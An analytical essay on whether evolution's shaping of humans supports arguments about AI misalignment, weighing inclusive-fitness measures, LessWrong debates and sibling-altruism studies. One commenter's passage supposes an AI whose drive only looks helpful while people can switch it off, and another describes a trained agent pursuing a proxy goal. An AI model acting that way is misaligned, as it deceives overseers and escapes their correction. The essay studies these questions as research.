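Writers on AI had said that evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) without specifying which offspring count towards it. From 2023 several critics argued that the conclusion changes once one asks what selection favours. Most of them wrote on LessWrong, a forum that also hosts Yudkowsky's 2007 essays. The argument is older than those essays. A January 2026 LessWrong post by Wei Dai is titled *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*.

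### Two women and three measures

Suppose two women each have a full sister, and each would raise two children without giving or receiving help. Each gets enough help from her sister to raise one more. Woman B gives no help and raises three children. Woman A spends so much time helping her sister that she raises one fewer child, for a total of two, and her sister raises three more than she otherwise would have.

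| | Woman A | Woman B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal fitness** | 2 | 3 | B, by 1 |
| **Inclusive fitness** | 2 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 | 3 − 1 = 2 | A, by ½ |
| **Folk inclusive fitness** | 2 + ½ × 3 = 3.5 | 3 | A, by ½ |

The inclusive fitness row subtracts the child that each woman had because of her sister's help, and the folk row does not. The child that A gave up needs no separate entry because the count of two children for A already leaves it out.

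Wild and West would get higher totals because they start from the population's average and remove only unusual help. If one woman in three helped as A does, the average woman would receive one child's worth of help and have 2⅔ children. Their method would then give A a total of 3 and B a total of 2.5, so A would still lead by half a child.

B's life is also the life A would have had if she had kept her third child instead of helping her sister. The table therefore compares two options open to one woman, and both kinds of inclusive fitness rank them the same way because she receives the same help in either case. The two measures can rank different women differently. Suppose that woman C gives no help, receives twice as much as the others, and has four children. Her folk total of 4 is higher than A's 3.5, but her inclusive fitness of 2 is lower than A's 2.5.

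This is not a problem for Fromhage and Jennions, because they use their totals only to compare the actions open to one individual. But anyone who asks whether modern people succeed or fail at IGF is comparing different people, often in different centuries, so the choice of measure can change the answer. A critic who calls A's sacrifice a departure from what evolution "wanted" is using personal fitness, even if the critic calls it something else.

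In other cases the choice makes no difference. A man who has a hundred extra children by donating sperm doesn't reduce the number his relatives have, so all three of his totals rise by a hundred. Men who could donate but don't are passing up offspring by any of these counts.

### Selection strength and selection target

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, disputed the premise that selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). In his view, selection favours particular traits at particular times, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

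Sotala imagines breeding peppered moths to be lighter. One gene has a light allele and a dark one, and among 100 moths, 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. Choosing by how pale the moths look, the breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the 120 light alleles become 5,400 and the 80 dark alleles become 2,600. Each light allele leaves an average of 45 copies and each dark one 32.5, so the light allele's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. Sotala thinks it would be strange to say the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the figures 45 and 32.5 measure how much the breeding favoured them.

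He argues that the arithmetic is the same when birds do the choosing. Soot from English factories once made dark moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths spread. When the air became cleaner, light moths took over again. His other example is bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote. Both traits spread while other bacteria are vulnerable. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that make only the antidote take over. The antidote is then useless too and disappears, and a toxin-maker can invade again.

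Sotala is cautious about reasoning from analogies, but he draws a hopeful conclusion about AI. Engineers who train a system to classify pictures don't keep reversing what they select for. If evolution's targets kept changing and it still produced people who want most of what it favoured, such as sex, children and the safety of children, then training with a constant target might produce AI systems that are more reliable than people.

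He also disputes the standard example of contraception. Foragers limited family size long before condoms, often by killing or neglecting infants. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Sotala infers that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that it still works as it did, but in conditions that now favour small families. One commenter answered that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. The commenter also raised sperm donors, and Sotala replied that selection could not have favoured using sperm banks because the ancestral environment had none.

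The longest reply under the post accepts Sotala's facts about evolution and agrees that "IGF is the objective" is "somewhat sloppy shorthand", but it still defends the analogy for three reasons.

First, the behavior that earns rewards also changes during some AI training. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, improved by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beat weak opponents stopped earning rewards once all the versions had learned to defend against it.

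The second is about cause and effect. Sotala's breeder chooses a colour first and then decides which moths reproduce. In nature the surroundings change first, and then whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce there spreads. The commenter thinks this makes survival and reproduction a better candidate for the objective than any rule about colour.

The third reason is that the claim is only that people's old drives, which they still have, now have different consequences. Likewise, an AI drive that was always aimed at something else might look like a wish to help people for as long as people could switch the AI off.

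Sotala then separated two versions of the argument. He accepted the weak version, that a goal may lead somewhere its makers did not intend once conditions change enough. He rejected the strong version, that human history gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become practically unrecognizable, though he thought many formulations implied it. His opponent answered that the weak version is the whole argument and is enough. Abstract drives such as curiosity or fear of death don't prescribe particular actions, so they can suddenly produce new ones. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people eradicated smallpox. Sotala agreed, but pointed out that people in antiquity would have understood why anyone would want to do that. If an AI's drives carried over to new situations in that way, he expected we would generally be happy with the result.

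The biological dispute bears on the commenter's second reason. Biologists who believe in a maximand make a similar argument more exactly. They hold that the traits selection favours change with circumstances but the formula that determines which traits do best stays the same, much as the best move in chess changes with the position while the aim of the game does not. If they are right, what Sotala describes as a changing target is only a change in which traits are favoured. If Allen and Nowak are right that individuals do not in general have an inclusive fitness, Sotala's description is closer to the truth, because no such formula exists for social traits.

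His moths can't settle the matter because a moth's colour mainly affects the moth itself, and the rival measures agree for such traits. The bacteria are a better test because making a toxin harms neighbours. But the main proofs about maximization describe populations that no mutant can invade, and a population that keeps cycling between toxin-makers and their rivals never reaches that state. The defenders of a maximand have therefore proved little about such cases.

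Sotala's hopeful conclusion about AI doesn't follow even if he is right about evolution. Another commenter mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The commenter argues that the mouse kept doing what training had reinforced, so anyone who looked at its history could have predicted its behaviour. But the researchers rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese throughout training, and this constant target still didn't produce a mouse that looked for cheese.

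### Whether humans are a success

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepted that evolution has something like a score and said that humans have done spectacularly well by it. He suggested counting copies of the genes that define a species, and estimated that humans score more than ten thousand times as high as a typical great ape species.

He applies this to the fear that a process aimed at one thing will produce a powerful AI that destroys what the process was aimed at. If intelligence tended to end reproduction in this way, he argues, we might expect to find the remains of other species that became clever, stopped breeding and died out, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant, but there are none. He allows that we would not be here if our own ancestors had gone that way, but says we could still have found traces of others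 that did. He doesn't think it matters that many individuals have no children, since evolution works through a great many trials, most of which fail.

A commenter on the post rejected the score, writing that selection favours a gene for increasing its share of the population, not for being numerous. In the commenter's example, gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A takes over and gene B disappears, even if the species dies out as a result.

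Another commenter objected that measuring success by relative share gives absurd results, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while spreading to every survivor would have a perfect score. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that organisms have defences against genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. The commenter thought selection between species was far too weak, compared with selection within them, to be what people mean when they say evolution shaped the human mind.

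The critic is right about the direction of selection. The Price equation divides by the average number of offspring, so growth that everyone shares drops out of it. The randomly paired birds are an example of gene A, because the allele for not helping spreads among them until each bird raises two offspring instead of three. Relative share is a poor score for a species, but that is a reason to doubt that species have scores. The shares of all the alleles of a gene always add up to 100%, so humanity as a whole can't gain or lose by this measure.

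Counting the genes that define humans is also a problem. Everybody has them, so selection among people cannot change how common they are. Washburn made the same mistake with the 99% of genes that strangers share.

One commenter proposed scoring species by total body mass instead. Only cattle score higher than humans on this measure, because people breed them for food. The same commenter noted that the world average of 2.3 children per woman was still above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and expected groups with few children to give way to groups with more. An opponent replied that culture now changes much faster than genes, so selection may not have time to cause that shift.

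Cannell thought arguments over the definition were nitpicking, because humans come out well on any reasonable one. That is true of measures of abundance, but none of the three quantities biologists have been disputing is such a measure. Each depends on what an individual could have done instead. Cannell's argument is stronger when he sets aside how well humans score by evolution's standard and asks whether the arrival of a new kind of mind was a catastrophe for the species. So far it has not been, but humans are the only species known to have reached that point, and effective contraception has been widely available for only a few generations. His opponents expect humans to break with evolution's goal once they have technology that nobody has yet, such as copying minds onto computers. Cannell rightly replies that such predictions are not evidence, though a good record so far isn't strong evidence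 against them either.

### Traits and molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, published on LessWrong in January 2026, criticizes the book by Yudkowsky and Soares for treating genes as molecules. A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA, while a Mendelian gene is a unit of inheritance, whatever it consists of. The essay says that selection acts on Mendelian genes.

If so, Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiment about replacing a child's DNA fails to show that people don't care about genetic fitness. If the child's descendants inherit the new material and it produces the same traits, selection would act on them much as before. On the essay's view, parents who want their traits to continue want something very close to what selection favours.

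The essay goes further and says that most humans are "(somewhat) 'aligned'" with spreading their genes, because most want there to be many people like themselves in body and behaviour. It adds that a stronger urge to reproduce might have produced fewer people, because people who cared about other things built industrial civilization, and the population then exploded. A commenter objected that this is impossible to measure, whereas birth rates are easy to measure and show people reproducing far more than chance would predict and far less than they could. The author agreed that this was the essay's most speculative point, but thought it plausible that evolution would have given people a stronger drive if that had helped spread their genes.

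The distinction between traits and molecules is sound, and Hamilton's theory relies on it, since relatedness concerns which version of a gene an individual has. The conclusion about human wishes needs more care. The hope for many people who walk upright and talk concerns features that everyone shares, so treating it as a match for what selection favours repeats Washburn's mistake. Selection can only favour a version that some people have and others lack. A matching wish would be for more descendants than one's neighbours have, or for nieces and nephews in place of strangers' children. Some people do want this, but it is much less common than wanting humanity to continue.

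Parents also hope their children will resemble them in things that are learned. A couple who adopt a child and pass on their language, faith and sense of humour may be entirely satisfied, though this changes neither their personal fitness nor their inclusive fitness on either definition. Treating genes as traits therefore brings human wishes closer to the direction of selection, but the two still differ.

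The essay has two other objections, which don't depend on what selection favours. The first is that evolution selects genomes, from which brains then develop, whereas engineers adjust the AI system itself. A genome may be unable to specify an abstract goal that every adult will have in every environment, so evolution's failure to do so is weak evidence about training, which is more like choosing a brain's connections than choosing a genome. The second is that researchers can now observe AI systems directly. One might estimate the deaths in a future war from the average of past wars, but it would be absurd to do that for a current war when there are reports from the front.

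Commenters agreed with much of this. One replied that evolution had only ever been an example of the underlying argument, which is that a good score in training doesn't show how a system gets the score, so it doesn't show what the system will do elsewhere. The commenter thought a person's upbringing was a closer comparison, with the brain's reward circuits corresponding to the training score and the adult's values to the result. That comparison doesn't lead to the same conclusions as evolution does.

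### How people know their siblings

Family life gives more direct evidence of what people aim at than any of these thought experiments. A person who aimed at inclusive fitness would need to know who their relatives were and would help them according to how closely they were related. Psychologists have studied how people's kindness to siblings varies with what they know.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the mind estimates relatedness from two cues that were reliable among our ancestors. One, available only to older siblings, is seeing their own mother care for a newborn, who is almost certain to be a brother or sister. The other, which younger siblings must rely on, is the number of years two children live together while their parents look after them.

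Researchers asked more than 600 people about their families, how often they did favours for each sibling, and how willing they would be to make sacrifices for that sibling. They also asked how disgusted people were by the idea of incest with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other people was. If altruism towards siblings and aversion to incest both depend on one hidden estimate of relatedness, the same cues should predict both.

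The results were as they expected. Among people judging an older sibling, more years living together went with more help and stronger aversion to incest. Among people who had seen their mother caring for a younger sibling as a baby, help and aversion were high however long the two had lived together. Across 128 pairs in which the person judged a younger sibling, the correlation between seeing the mother's care and helping was 0.32, and 0.22 after controlling for years together. The correlation between years together and helping was 0.24, but only 0.04 after controlling for seeing the mother's care.

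People's beliefs about relatedness mattered less than these cues. When Lieberman and colleagues controlled for how long siblings had lived together, beliefs no longer predicted most of the outcomes. Even people who believed a sibling was adopted or a stepsibling were more generous to those they had lived with longer.

This is a correlation, and it would be unethical to test it by assigning babies to families at random. Disapproval of incest in general rose with the years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with one of the same sex. A stable, affectionate home might explain why children who live together longer are more generous, but it would not explain that difference. Lieberman and colleagues admitted that some unidentified cue that closely accompanies these two cues might be responsible.

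Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, found that the same two cues affected sibling altruism in six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Lieberman was a co-author, so the replication was not fully independent. The team also found that seeing one's father with a newborn, which would help distinguish full siblings from half-siblings who share only a mother, did not affect altruism.

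Unrelated children who grow up together provide a natural experiment. In kibbutzim, Israeli communal settlements where children of the same age lived together, people seldom married those they had grown up with. In Taiwan, some families adopted a baby girl to raise as a future wife for their son, and these couples had fewer children and more divorces than others. Sznycer and colleagues report that unrelated children raised together can also become more generous to one another, though other scholars have disputed the evidence from both the kibbutzim and Taiwan. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of households with children from several relationships, reports that living together is more influential than genetic relatedness.

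These findings fit what biologists mean by design. Hamilton's rule explains why selection would favour kindness that depends on such cues, since for most of human history the children who shared a mother's care were siblings. But the cues are a poor substitute for a wish to maximize inclusive fitness, because anyone with that wish would correct their errors. For example, Hamilton's rule requires twice as large a benefit to justify helping a half-sibling from the mother's second marriage as to justify helping a full sibling at the same cost, but a child sees the same thing when the mother nurses either one.

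The small effect of knowledge is more telling. People who know that a sibling is adopted are still kinder to that sibling the longer they have lived together, even though they have the relevant fact. This supports Soares's claim that a mind can understand what selection favoured without caring about it. The evidence is a weaker guide to AI, because people learn about genetics late in childhood or not at all, while AI systems learn what their makers want from the start.

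The evidence fits personal fitness badly, because that measure gives no reason to help a sibling unless the helper also gains. But the evidence can't distinguish inclusive fitness from folk inclusive fitness. Both give relatives' extra children a weight of r and predict kindness that depends on signs of kinship. A theory that only tracks alleles and denies that individuals maximize anything would predict the same kindness.

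### The argument, step by step

The evolutionary argument is that selection optimized our ancestors for IGF, people don't aim at it, and hard optimization therefore need not produce a mind that wants what it was optimized for. How well each step holds up depends on which biologists are right. None of the AI writers or their critics compared the steps with the biological positions in this way, so the assessments below are inferences from the positions already described.

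| If biologists conclude that | Did selection optimize our ancestors for it? | Do people aim at it? | Can one say how far a person falls short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals act as if maximizing inclusive fitness | Yes, as a description of design | No | Yes, if one knows who helped whom |
| Individuals act as if maximizing folk inclusive fitness | Yes, as a description of design | No | Yes, compared with what that person could have done |
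| Individuals have no maximand | Only as shorthand for which alleles spread | No | No |

The third column is the same in every row, and this is the step that people writing about AI most need. People do not add up their children, subtract those they owe to others' help, and count each niece as half a child. They don't do the folk version of this calculation either, so they cannot be aiming at the total. The modest conclusion that a process can favour one thing and produce minds that want others therefore does not depend on how biologists settle their dispute.

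If West, Gardner and Wild are right, the objective is well defined. But they claim that organisms look designed to maximize inclusive fitness, roughly as an eye looks designed to see, and no one expects an eye to want to see. The theory predicts feelings such as kindness toward people one grew up with, not a wish for inclusive fitness. On this view, a person's indifference to inclusive fitness isn't a sign that selection went wrong, and the gap that matters is between what people's feelings once achieved and what they achieve now. Writers on AI can accept this, because they worry about the same kind of gap. But it does make the phrase "evolution failed to align humans" misleading, since selection was not producing a wish for fitness.

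Even if there is no maximand, selection still has a direction, because at any moment some alleles are spreading and others are declining, and we can often tell which. In the earlier game with synergy, selection favours more helping when 10% of birds help and less when 60% do. Birds would raise the most offspring if they all helped, but selection doesn't lead there, and no other total is a target that either population has missed. For people, we could still say that alleles that incline them to have small families are probably declining, other things being equal, but not that humanity now achieves some low percentage of an evolutionary maximum.

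This matters most for arguments about how far human values depart from inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). Soares expects that an AI whose objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include IGF would produce a bad future. Using humans as evidence for that requires knowing how large the departure is in practice, and Cannell and his critics reached opposite answers because they chose different measures. If there is no quantity that organisms are designed to maximize, neither answer has a clear meaning.

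The dispute also affects Yudkowsky's description of fitness as an exact and simple loss function. He argued that even a precise target, applied relentlessly, does not become a goal of the resulting mind. Humans are a weaker example of this if the target is only approximately defined, holds only for weak selection, or doesn't exist for behaviour that affects others, because it is less surprising when a vague target fails to become a goal.

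AI writers could avoid most of this dispute by choosing better examples. A taste for sugar mainly affects the person who has it. For such traits, personal fitness and the two kinds of inclusive fitness rank a person's options in the same order, and even biologists who deny that individuals maximize inclusive fitness mostly accept that selection improves such traits. Our ancestors' liking for sweet food therefore evolved under about as clear a target as evolution offers. It is uncertain how much Oreos now reduce the number of children people have, since many of the diseases they contribute to come late in life, but we don't need an exact figure to see that the liking has outlasted its usefulness. Contraception, which AI writers mention more often, concerns the number of children and raises questions about nieces, grandchildren and help among relatives that the food example does not.

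The uncertainty doesn't carry over to AI training itself. Engineers write down the score they train a network on and can compute it for any behaviour, so there is no dispute about whether it exists. They may still have chosen the wrong score, and the network may learn something else that happens to score well.
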